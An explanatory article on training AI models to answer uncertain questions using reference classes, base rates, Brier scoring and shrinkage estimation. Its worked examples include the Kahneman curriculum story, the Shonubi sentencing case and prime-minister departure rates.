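# Training AI models to answer unpredictable questions with reference classes and base rates

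## What are reference classes and base rates, and why would an assistant use them?

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out by finding similar past cases and counting their outcomes. Insurers set premiums this way. People now ask AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a government will fall or how long a project will take. One proposal is to train the assistants to start from the record of similar cases, and to give a range when a single number would mislead.

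Suppose a user writes that her company is six months into replacing its payroll software, that the supplier promises to finish in four more, and that she would like to know how long it will really take. An assistant could go through what she has described (the old data is across, two of the three modules work, the supplier seems competent), add a month for slippage and answer "about five months". Or it could look for other companies of that size that replaced their payroll software, and see what happened to them from the same stage onwards. Say it finds 25. Five gave up, and of the 20 that finished, 16 needed between 7 and 19 more months. The assistant would then tell her that about one such project in five never finishes, and that if hers does, 7 to 19 months is a fair range. (The figures are imaginary.)

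The 25 companies are a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. The share of them that gave up, 20%, is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the class. A forecaster who judges a case from such a record is taking the outside view. The five-month answer took the inside view, which judges a case from its own details. "About five months" is also a point forecast, a single number given as the answer. The span from 7 to 19 months is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true figure with a stated probability, here 80% if the project finishes at all. The written reasoning that comes with a forecast is its rationale. It matters a good deal because it gives the user something to object to ("none of those companies had our supplier"), which a number alone rarely does.

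### The curriculum project

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and in particular from a meeting Kahneman describes in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s, he talked officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education into a high-school course on judgment and decision making, and put together a team to write it. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. At the meeting, Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

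Then Kahneman asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same point on. Fox, whose own estimate had been in line with everyone else's, thought for a while and said that about 40% of those teams had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with those, Fox said it was below average, but not by much. The group debated this for a few minutes and carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took eight years. By then Kahneman had left Israel and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

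This is weak evidence, because Fox was reporting from memory on an unstated number of teams, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. But it is instructive that Fox knew the other teams' record and still wrote down something near two years, because he had not connected those teams with his own until Kahneman asked. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman describes this as one individual with "two completely different views of the problem".

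The details of a plan can mislead even people who know them well, because many unlikely problems can together make a delay likely. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explain this in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather is good enough. Each failure is unlikely, and anyone checking the plan step by step will rightly judge it so. But ten independent hazards of 5% each leave a 40% chance that at least one will occur (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A record of finished projects already includes such delays, so a forecaster can account for them without having thought of each hazard. Kahneman and Tversky claimed only that attention to the record offers "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions". Nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically, and the experiments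 with human forecasters came later.

An assistant is in something like Fox's position. Its training text contains accounts of a great many late projects and fallen governments, but the user's message is almost entirely about one case, told by someone close to it. Kahneman and Tversky thought that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, keeps people from seeing that the record of similar cases is relevant. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* likewise describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. So an assistant that reasons only from what the user has written adopts the user's inside view along with the facts. This is the main argument for training it to look at similar cases first. One difficulty is that the payroll project belongs to many classes with different base rates. Kahneman later advised consulting several classes and thinking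 harder if they disagree.

### Scoring a forecast

To find out whether base rates improve an assistant's answers, somebody has to mark the answers. The usual mark for probabilities is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. It takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over the questions:

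Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong direction every time. Here are three forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government fall by June? | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Will the tax bill pass this year? | 0.3 | no (0) | 0.09 |
| Will the bridge open on time? | 0.1 | yes (1) | 0.81 |

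The average is 0.31. A forecaster who said 50% all three times would have scored 0.25, so the one confident miss more than cancelled out the gains from the two decent forecasts.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state probabilities they don't believe. His version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones used here. If a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Her expected score is lowest when she states the probability she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

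A single Brier score combines two abilities worth distinguishing, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 20% of the events a forecaster calls 20% likely should happen. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more, which is poor calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

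In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 40 will finish late. Ana knows only the base rate, so she gives every project a 40% chance of being late. She is perfectly calibrated and her Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better), but her forecasts don't distinguish one project from another. Ben looks more closely and gives 50 projects a 70% chance of being late, of which 35 are, and the other 50 a 10% chance, of which 5 are. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.15 because his forecasts separate projects that are more likely to be late from those that are less likely, which is called discrimination. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) shows that, in general, a score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. For Ben that is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

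The last term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. With a base rate of b it equals b(1 − b), which is also the expected score of a forecaster who states b every time. This can be very small. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, and one of them is elected. The forecast is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is about 0.01, but it contains no information about which cardinal will be pope. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) describes a model that forecast whether newly coined words would turn up in a given community in a given year. Its score of 0.067 is low, but the words turned up 90.2% of the time, so forecasting 90.2% every time would have scored 0.088. The model removed about a quarter of that error.

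So an assistant that relies on base rates needs to be more than calibrated. If it gave every user with a payroll project the same 20% chance of failure, it might be right on average for years, but no user would learn whether to worry about her own project. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about rain. It says that a forecast giving the same chance of rain every day can be calibrated, but that people can fit their decisions better to a more refined one.

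Current models can fail in the opposite way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related biology experiments and asked how likely it was that a further hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Given one true hypothesis and one false one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the true one the higher probability about 74% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. But neither model had a significantly better Brier score than it would have had by answering 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination, so even a correct base rate can do harm if a model gives it too much weight relative to the evidence.

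### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call questions unpredictable for different reasons, and an assistant's response should depend on the reason. Sometimes the outcome is random, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, whose flips no one can predict with more than 50% accuracy, however much information they have. In such cases, it makes sense for the assistant to state the rate and stop looking for more information.

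In other cases the forecaster lacks information that exists (epistemic uncertainty). In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) describes two men drawing from the same urn. One knows only that it holds red balls and black balls, so he has to bet as if the chances were even. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he puts the chance of red at 75%. The first man needs to look inside the urn. The payroll user's assistant could often get its missing information by searching for the supplier's history or asking the user a question.

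The third difficulty is that there may be no comparable record. The economist Knight gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, a decision so particular that there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Kahneman and Tversky's examples, from 1977, were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Knight thought such cases differ from others in degree, since nothing is absolutely unique and a loose enough idea of similarity will always produce some class. Sometimes a change of units helps. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the costs of developing two quite different products may have little in common, but the percentages by which such projects overrun their budgets can be compared.

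Most real questions involve several kinds of uncertainty. Whether a government falls this year may depend on a coalition partner who has privately made up his mind, a scandal nobody can foresee, and an electoral system that has been used in only three elections. Some questions are hard only because the user has left something out, such as whether a reshuffle under a new prime minister counts as the government falling. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) treats this underspecification as a separate source of uncertainty, neither random nor quite a lack of knowledge about the world. It cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in one collection of Google queries are ambiguous in this way. A base rate doesn't help with such a question until the user clarifies what she means.

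### Base rates and ranges are separate choices

Using a base rate is different from giving a range, though both can seem like ways of being modest. An assistant that answers "20%" because 5 of 25 similar projects failed has taken the outside view and made a point forecast. A range can come entirely from the inside view. The curriculum team's estimates ran from one and a half to two and a half years, and the project took over five years longer than the highest estimate. Scenarios, which describe how events might lead to one outcome or another, can also come from the inside view, which Kahneman and Lovallo define as anchoring predictions on "plans and scenarios". Three vivid scenarios for the payroll project could all leave out the possibility that the company gives up.

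Whether an assistant uses reference classes and base rates depends on its training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of what it knows about past cases. Developers then train it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Igoe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an open model, with a reward of one minus the squared gap between its stated probability and the truth, and both its calibration and its discrimination improved. This reward scores only the final probability, so a model can earn it with a well-chosen reference class, a poor one that happens to have the right rate, or none. The version of their model that stated a probability without any written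 reasoning did slightly better than the version that reasoned first.

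## Why is there no single correct reference class?

The payroll user's assistant compared her company with 25 others of its size and found that 20% had given up. It could just as well have used her supplier's past customers. Suppose the supplier has installed its software 40 times, always at much larger companies, and two of those customers (5%) gave up. Her project belongs to both classes and both counts are accurate, but one rate is four times the other. The reference class problem is that nothing about the project determines which rate to use.

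A case can belong to two classes, F and G, where the outcome occurred in a share *p* of the Fs and a different share *q* of the Gs. The forecaster wants the rate among cases that are both F and G, but she can't calculate it from *p* and *q*, and often there are no records of such cases. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) illustrates this with a puzzle that AI researchers call the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are usually pacifists while Republicans usually aren't.

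Suppose 900 of 1,000 Quakers are pacifists, 100 of 1,000 Republicans are, and 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 could be pacifists, or none of them, without changing either total. So rates of 90% and 10% are compatible with any rate for Quaker Republicans like Nixon. Averaging the two rates to get 50% would also be a guess.

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In one example, he asked whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. Smith has many attributes, so he belongs to many classes, each with its own death rate. Venn treated probability as a frequency in a long series of cases, so Smith had no probability of surviving until somebody put him in a series. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who also thought of probabilities as frequencies, gave the problem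 its name and proposed a rule for solving it.

### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* quotes it. This works well when one class sits inside another. If the assistant has plenty of records both for companies in general and for companies the size of the user's, it should use the second group. But the rule doesn't determine which class to use when the classes only overlap, as with Quakers and Republicans, or with companies of this size and customers of this supplier.

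Narrowing a reference class also quickly reduces the number of cases in it. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), a forum post by a superforecaster (someone consistently among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments), looks for a class that would help predict whether Kim Jong-un will stay alive. North Korean men of his age seem a poor match, so the post tries Kim's family, then dictators, then dictators of small countries. It ends with dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program and was later killed, a class that has only Kim in it.

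The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the broadest one that can't be divided into groups with different rates. If companies that start in spring give up as often as companies that start in autumn, the assistant should pool them so that it has more cases to count. It should count companies with messy old data separately if they give up more often.

The phrase "no way of dividing it" causes the difficulty. There are nearly 17 million ways to split 25 companies into two groups, and more than nine in ten of them leave the groups with different failure rates. One split puts the five failures in one group and the 20 survivors in the other. Salmon ruled out splits made by looking at the outcomes, but many accidental ones remain, such as splitting companies by whether their names have an even number of letters. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem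 at Scale* (2025) points out that, with finite data, nobody can satisfy or even verify a requirement about every possible division.

Henry Kyburg, another American philosopher, wrote rules for reference classes that conflict. He expressed each base rate as a range, because a small class leaves a lot of doubt about the underlying rate. Two ranges conflict if neither lies inside the other. In simplified form, his rules are to drop the broader class if it conflicts with a narrower one it contains, and to use the tighter range if they don't conflict.

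Suppose the assistant finds 400 payroll replacements at companies of every size, including the 25 at companies like the user's. Companies abandoned 72 of the 400 replacements (18%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 22% for the underlying rate. They abandoned 5 of the 25 in the smaller class, which gives an interval of 7% to 41%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the small class gives no reason to distrust the large one, and the assistant would use 14% to 22%. If they had abandoned 15 of the 25, the small class's interval would have been 39% to 79%. That conflicts with the large class, so the assistant would use the small one instead.

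Kyburg's rules work less well for Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. The range for the share of pacifists is about 88% to 92% among Quakers and about 8% to 12% among Republicans, and neither class contains the other. A later version of the theory uses the shortest range that covers both, 8% to 92%. This is defensible, but the range is too wide to help anyone judge whether Nixon is a pacifist.

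### Treating the choice as a statistical problem

The law professor Edward Cheng had a more practical suggestion. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), he draws on model selection, the methods statisticians use to decide how much detail a model should have. A broad class can be biased, because many of its members differ from the case at hand. A narrow class is noisy, because chance has a large effect on small counts. The expected squared error of an estimated rate is the sum of the two:

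Expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true failure rate at companies the size of the user's is 30%. The 18% from all 400 companies is then about 12 percentage points off, and adding more companies of every size wouldn't reduce that error. An estimate from 25 similar-sized companies would be right on average and typically about 9 points off by chance, so it would still be more accurate. With only 10 similar-sized companies, the typical error would be more than 14 points, and the broad class would be more accurate. The two are about equally accurate at 14 or 15 companies.

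In practice, the assistant doesn't know the true rate, so it has to judge from the data whether a separate rate for similar companies is worth having. A popular measure is Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability it gives to the cases on record. Lower scores are better. Fitting the record more closely lowers the score, and each extra quantity raises it. With the total held at 72 failures among 400 companies, a single rate for everyone scores better if 7 of the 25 similar companies failed, but a separate rate for the 25 scores better if 8 did. One more failure among the 25 would therefore move the forecast from 18% to 32%, which is a good reason to prefer methods that blend the two classes gradually.

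Model selection works well for deciding how finely to divide a large set of records, but it helps less when there are no records of cases like the one being forecast. A model could estimate one effect for company size and another for the supplier, and add them to forecast the outcome of the user's project. But the supplier has never had a small customer, so no data can show whether adding the effects is valid. It might not be if, for example, the supplier's success depends on its customers having large IT departments.

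Franklin replied to Cheng by proposing to select features instead. In his approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right class consists of the cases that share every feature that varies with the outcome. This sensibly excludes features like the number of letters in a company's name. But measuring whether a feature varies with the outcome requires a set of cases to measure it in. The class of cases that share every relevant feature may also be empty, as it is for the payroll user.

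### Why Bayesians have the problem too

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that every main interpretation of probability, not only those based on counting cases, either has the reference class problem or avoids it by giving no guidance. He includes the Bayesian interpretation, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. He argues that Bayesians can't avoid choosing a class by considering everything they know about a case.

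He goes through the interpretations in turn. On the classical view, a probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, but the share depends on how one lists them. Failure is one of two outcomes if the payroll project can finish or fail, and one of three if it can finish on time, finish late or fail. On the logical view, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence someone puts in. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and somebody has to say what belongs to the set-up. (Is it this supplier working for anyone, or this supplier working for this company with its current staff?)

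The most permissive Bayesians avoid the reference class problem because they ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. One person may give the project a 5% chance of failure and another 20%, and neither has made a mistake. Hájek objects that such a theory is no guide to what to believe. Most people want to add that beliefs should reflect known frequencies, but then they have to say which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't help until we know which objective considerations should constrain them.

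Updating on evidence doesn't remove the choice of reference class either. An assistant could start from the 20% for small companies and then adjust for the supplier's good record. To use Bayes' rule, it needs to know how much more common such suppliers are among projects that succeed than among those that fail, and it has to choose a set of projects to estimate this from. Similarly, a DNA match counts heavily against a suspect if few other people would match, but that number depends on which population the expert looks at.

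Hájek's own answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Textbooks usually derive them from other probabilities, defining the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. On his view, the payroll project has no single probability of failing. It has one probability of failing given that the company is small, another given that this supplier is doing the work, and so on, and these can all be correct at once.

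Two forecasters who say 20% and 5% may both have counted properly within different reference classes, and further counting within either class won't show that one of them is wrong. An estimate of 20% is incomplete until the forecaster names the class, such as "companies this size". But the user has to decide whether to keep paying for her old software, so she needs to know which probability to act on. Hájek accepts that his answer leaves this question open.

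*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions, though they can't solve it for a single one. With thousands of finished projects, a developer can check whether an assistant's forecasts were right on average for small companies, each supplier's customers and any other sufficiently large group, and correct them where they weren't. This is easier for an assistant with millions of users than it was for Fox at Kahneman's meeting, provided that somebody records the outcomes.

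### The heroin courier

Charles Shonubi's prison term depended on which reference class a federal court chose. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), a customs inspector at New York's JFK airport became suspicious of Shonubi after a flight from Nigeria on December 10, 1991. Over the next two days, Shonubi passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Federal sentencing rules tied the prison term to the total amount of heroin he had smuggled, so Weinstein had to estimate how much he had carried on those trips.

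Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and imposed a sentence of 151 months. The appeals court sent the case back, asking for "specific evidence" of the amount, and Weinstein held a long hearing. The government's statistician, David Boyum, had records of 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at JFK in the same period, who carried 432.1 grams on average. He had a computer pick seven of their loads at random, add them up and repeat this 100,000 times. From the results, he calculated a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried a total of at least 2,090 grams before his last trip.

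That 99% assumes that the seven earlier trips were like seven random draws from the 117. David Schum, one of the court's own experts, doubted it. He put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about what it would be like to swallow them, and concluded that couriers have to work up to such a load. So he started Shonubi at the smallest load among the 117 and increased it with each trip. A footnote in *United States v. Shonubi* sets out the competing methods, and most of these totals come from it:

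| Assumption about the earlier trips | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Average load of the 117 couriers | 3,452 g |
| Same load as on the last trip | 3,419 g |
| Judge's own estimate, with smaller and less certain early loads | 2,110 g |
| Load grew by equal steps | 1,930 g |
| Load grew more slowly at first | 1,479 g |

The largest total is more than twice the smallest, and the difference comes from assumptions about how couriers behave. The class itself was also a problem, because all 117 couriers had been caught, whereas Shonubi had got through on his seven earlier trips. If customs officers are more likely to catch people with heavy loads, the 117 carried more than couriers usually do. Michael Finkelstein, the defense's statistician, pointed out that weighing four balloons chosen at random is a fair way to estimate the weight of 103, but the couriers were not a random sample.

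*Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, raises a more basic question. Shonubi was a heroin courier, but he was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so why estimate his loads from other couriers and not from other toll collectors? The natural answer is that a courier's load depends on how much a person can swallow and what the trade pays, and collecting tolls affects neither. I see nothing wrong with that answer, but we get it from knowing how smuggling works and couldn't get it by counting cases.

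 The same kind of knowledge led Schum and Boyum to different totals.

The appeals court never chose a reference class. Newman wrote that the records of the 117 arguably provided some basis for an estimate, but showed what other people had done. The court ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams alone, and Shonubi got 97 months. In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), Weinstein agreed that the shorter sentence was just but objected to the reasoning. He argued that the rules of evidence have no special category of "specific" evidence and that judges should give any relevant evidence the weight it deserves.

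A reference class can predict well and still be unfair to use, and a more accurate estimate of the rate doesn't make it fairer. The 117 were all Nigerian, and the blog post *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) asks whether people should bear burdens because of attributes such as national origin. It also notes that the statistics bore on Shonubi's punishment and not on his guilt.

### Would Ghislaine Maxwell survive the year?

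In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell would be alive on January 1, 2021. She was in a New York jail awaiting trial over her part in Jeffrey Epstein's sexual abuse of girls, and Epstein had died in a New York jail the year before. In a comment under *Multitudinous outside views*, a forecaster describes disagreeing with another about this question. The other forecaster started from actuarial tables for 58-year-old American women, which gave a 0.3% chance of death, and thought the evidence was far too weak to raise this to 10%. The commenter didn't think the tables were a plausible starting point, because most of what mattered about Maxwell had nothing to do with natural death.

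The comment describes the move from 0.3% to 10% as a 33.3-fold increase in log-odds, but 33.3 is the ratio of the two probabilities. The odds rise from 0.003/0.997 to 0.1/0.9, a factor of about 37. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 0.3% should go to 10% only if the evidence is about 37 times as likely in cases where the person dies as in cases where she survives. A few facts about a prisoner seem unlikely to be such strong evidence.

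A forecast of 10% sounds less demanding if one separates the causes of death. The actuarial figure mostly reflects illness among women who aren't in jail. The risk of suicide or murder in custody is additional, and a 10% forecast assigns nearly 10 percentage points to it. The tables provide almost no evidence about whether that is reasonable. Prominent defendants in jail awaiting trial would be a more useful class, but it is small, and anyone who builds it with Epstein in mind will be inclined to define it to include him. The forecaster who rejected the tables had a good objection to them, but that objection doesn't establish that 10% is a good estimate.

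Maxwell survived the year. This doesn't settle the argument, because her survival was likely under both forecasts, at 99.7% in one and 90% in the other.

### What makes a choice sensible

*Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class* (Rhee, 2007) concludes that such probabilities only seem objective, because somebody has to select the class. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (Nance, 2007) argues that the people who use them never needed a uniquely correct class that they could find without judgment. Nance's position is more useful for forecasting. Several classes may be reasonable for the payroll project, but the class of companies with an even number of letters in their names is not.

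A sensible reference class is relevant to the causes of the outcome. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of predicting Tesla's stock price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but it was now $1,800, so the record of past prices was nearly useless. How much such prices tend to move in six months is more relevant. The author recalls using the probabilities implied by options prices for questions like this, and doing much better than other superforecasters who built their own models from past prices.

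The class also needs enough cases to estimate the rate accurately. For a rate of 20%, the typical error due to chance is 8 percentage points with 25 cases, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. The easiest way to get more cases is to accept less similar ones, which makes the class less relevant. How much similarity to give up depends on how different the extra cases are, as in the calculation with 14 or 15 companies.

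Finally, the forecaster should avoid a convenient reference class, which is one chosen because its base rate supports an answer she already prefers. Suppose the payroll user hopes for good news, and the assistant leaves out two of the five failed projects because those companies "weren't really committed". The failure rate drops from 20% to 13%. But companies that give up nearly always look uncommitted afterwards, and nobody can tell yet whether the user's company will look that way. The forecaster should decide which projects to include using only what she could have known at the same stage of each one, and she should apply the same rule to successes and failures.

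Courts sometimes have a reason to choose a reference class that favors one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a rule that would always give the accused the most favorable class, and points out a drawback. If a DNA profile matches one person in 10 in one population and one in 100 million in another, always using the first figure could make strong evidence look weak. A court might accept some weakening of the evidence to protect innocent people. An assistant estimating how the payroll user's project is likely to go has no similar reason to choose a class because it favors one outcome.

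Her two original classes both pass these tests reasonably well. Company size and the supplier's skill plausibly affect the outcome, 25 and 40 cases are enough for a rough rate, and the assistant didn't choose either class for the rate it gives. The assistant can tell her both rates and explain that the supplier's 5% comes entirely from much larger companies. It can also ask whether anyone at her company has done this before, since the larger companies might have had that experience and the smaller ones lacked it.

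## How is a forecast calculated from several reference classes?

A user asks an assistant whether her country's prime minister will leave office within twelve months. He leads a minority coalition, a group of governing parties with fewer than half the seats in parliament, and a scandal over party donations broke in the autumn. Of 200 prime ministers on record, 30 left within a year (15%). Twelve of the 200 led minority coalitions after a scandal, and 6 of those left within a year (50%). (These and later figures about prime ministers are imaginary.) No philosophical rule determines which class is correct, but the assistant can combine the two in a way it can explain and defend.

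### Writing the rule and counting the cases

The assistant should write down which cases it will count before it looks at how they turned out. Here it takes the prime ministers of 50 parliamentary democracies who were in office on January 1 of 1990, 2000, 2010 or 2020, which makes 200 cases. Counting every January would add many more cases, but they wouldn't all be separate pieces of evidence, because someone who governed for eleven years would supply about ten cases of staying in office.

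The rule also needs a definition of leaving. Resignation, electoral defeat and death count, but a prime minister who resigns and returns two weeks later with a new coalition hasn't left. "Scandal" is harder to define. People remember the scandals that brought governments down, so a class built from memory will contain too many departures. A better test is whether an official inquiry into the prime minister or a minister had opened in the previous six months, because a researcher can check this without knowing what happened next.

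### Converting between periods

If the user asks about six months instead of twelve, halving 15% is slightly wrong. At a constant rate, a prime minister who survives the year has to survive two half-years with equal chances, and those chances multiply. With a one-year probability of p, the probability of leaving within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^t

At a constant rate, a 15% chance of leaving within a year means a chance of 1 − √0.85, or about 7.8%, within six months. The chance within two years is about 28%, slightly less than double, because someone who leaves in the first year can't leave again in the second. Halving or doubling the yearly chance is less accurate at high rates. A 50% chance in a year is a 29% chance in six months and a 75% chance in two years.

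Political risk is rarely constant. If an election is due in ten months, most of the year's risk comes after the first six months, and 7.8% is too high. The formula also treats all prime ministers as equally secure. Suppose half of them have a 30% chance of leaving each year and the other half have none. The average is still 15% in the first year, but fewer of the insecure ones remain in the second, so only 25.5% of the group will have left after two years. It is better to count outcomes over the period the user asked about, and to convert only when the records don't allow that.

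### Shrinking the small class towards the large one

The 50% rate comes from only 12 cases, so chance could easily have moved it by 14 percentage points. The 15% rate is much less affected by chance, but it mostly describes prime ministers in less trouble. Shrinkage moves the small class's rate towards the rate of the larger class that contains it, and moves it further when the small class has fewer cases.

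The usual method starts with a prior, a description of what the forecaster believes about a rate before counting the cases in the class. A beta prior has two settings, a and b, which act like imaginary cases: a of them in which the event happened and b in which it didn't. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, give the resulting estimate after x events in n real cases:

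(x + a) / (n + a + b)

Suppose the assistant gives the prior the weight of 20 cases. At the 15% rate, 3 of those cases are departures. Adding them to the 6 departures in the other 12 cases gives an estimate of (6 + 3) / (12 + 20), or about 28%, for the user's prime minister. This is a weighted average of the two rates, with 20/32 of the weight on 15% and 12/32 on 50%.

The 12 cases count twice, once on their own and once among the 200. Without them, the larger class has a rate of 13% and the forecast drops to 27%, so the overlap distorts the forecast only slightly. It would distort it more if the small class made up half of the large one.

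The choice of 20 matters much more. It depends on how far the forecaster expects the true rates for different kinds of prime minister to lie from the overall 15%. If those rates are all close to 15%, a class with an observed rate of 50% has probably had an unusual run, so the prior should have a lot of weight. If they vary widely, the forecaster should give more weight to the 12 cases.

| Weight of the prior | Typical distance of a class's true rate from 15% | Forecast |
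|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 15 points | 40% |
| 20 cases | 8 points | 28% |
| 100 cases | 4 points | 19% |

### Estimating the weight from data

A forecaster with records of many classes can estimate the weight by measuring how much the classes' rates differ. Holsbø and Perduca (2018), in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, did this for violent crime in Norwegian towns. They chose the beta prior with the same average and spread as the towns' 2016 rates. This prior had the weight of 922 inhabitants. The highest recorded rate, 1.8%, was in a town of 1,054 people, and shrinking it toward the average reduced it to 1.2%. The rate for Oslo, with 658,390 people, barely changed. In simulations based on the Norwegian data, the shrunken rates had a smaller total squared error than the raw ones.

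The same shortcut would work badly for prime ministers because their classes are small. Suppose the assistant sorts its 200 cases into classes of about 12, and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Since variances add, the true rates have a standard deviation of only about 8 points (13² − 10² ≈ 8²), which gives a weight of roughly 20. If the assistant treated all 13 points as real differences, it would get a weight of about 7 and a forecast of 37%.

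A hierarchical model separates real differences between classes from chance variation in the observed counts. It assumes that each class has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates the rates and the distribution together. A full version also allows for uncertainty about the weight, which Holsbø and Perduca's method ignores. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that models of this kind pull groups with weak data more towards the common average and give them less weight in calculating it.

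The appropriate weight varies between problems, so an assistant can't memorize a standard one. *Rgbp* (2016), which describes a statistics package, estimates a weight of 684 patients in a hospital example. A hospital with 67 patients and an observed rate of 4.5% therefore gets an estimate of 3.1%, close to the average of 3%. The weight is this large because it takes hundreds of cases to tell apart rates that are low and similar to each other. The fortunes of prime ministers may differ enough that a weight of 20 is reasonable.

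The statistician Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that, under certain conditions, shrinking three or more estimates reduces their total expected squared error. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applied his method to baseball averages and to rates of an infectious disease. Individual estimates can still get worse. If the true rate for scandal-hit minority coalitions is 50%, shrinking to 28% makes this user's forecast worse, even though shrinking estimates helps an assistant that answers thousands of such questions.

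Shrinkage also works less well if the size of a class is related to its rate, as simulations in *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016) illustrate. This is a concern here because governments that fall quickly are less likely to be in office on any given January 1. The most fragile kinds of government therefore have the fewest cases, and the formula pulls their rates hardest towards the average.

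### Events that have never happened

The user then asks whether the president will dismiss the prime minister this year. No president of her country has done so in 50 years. The observed rate is therefore zero, but that doesn't show that a dismissal is impossible.

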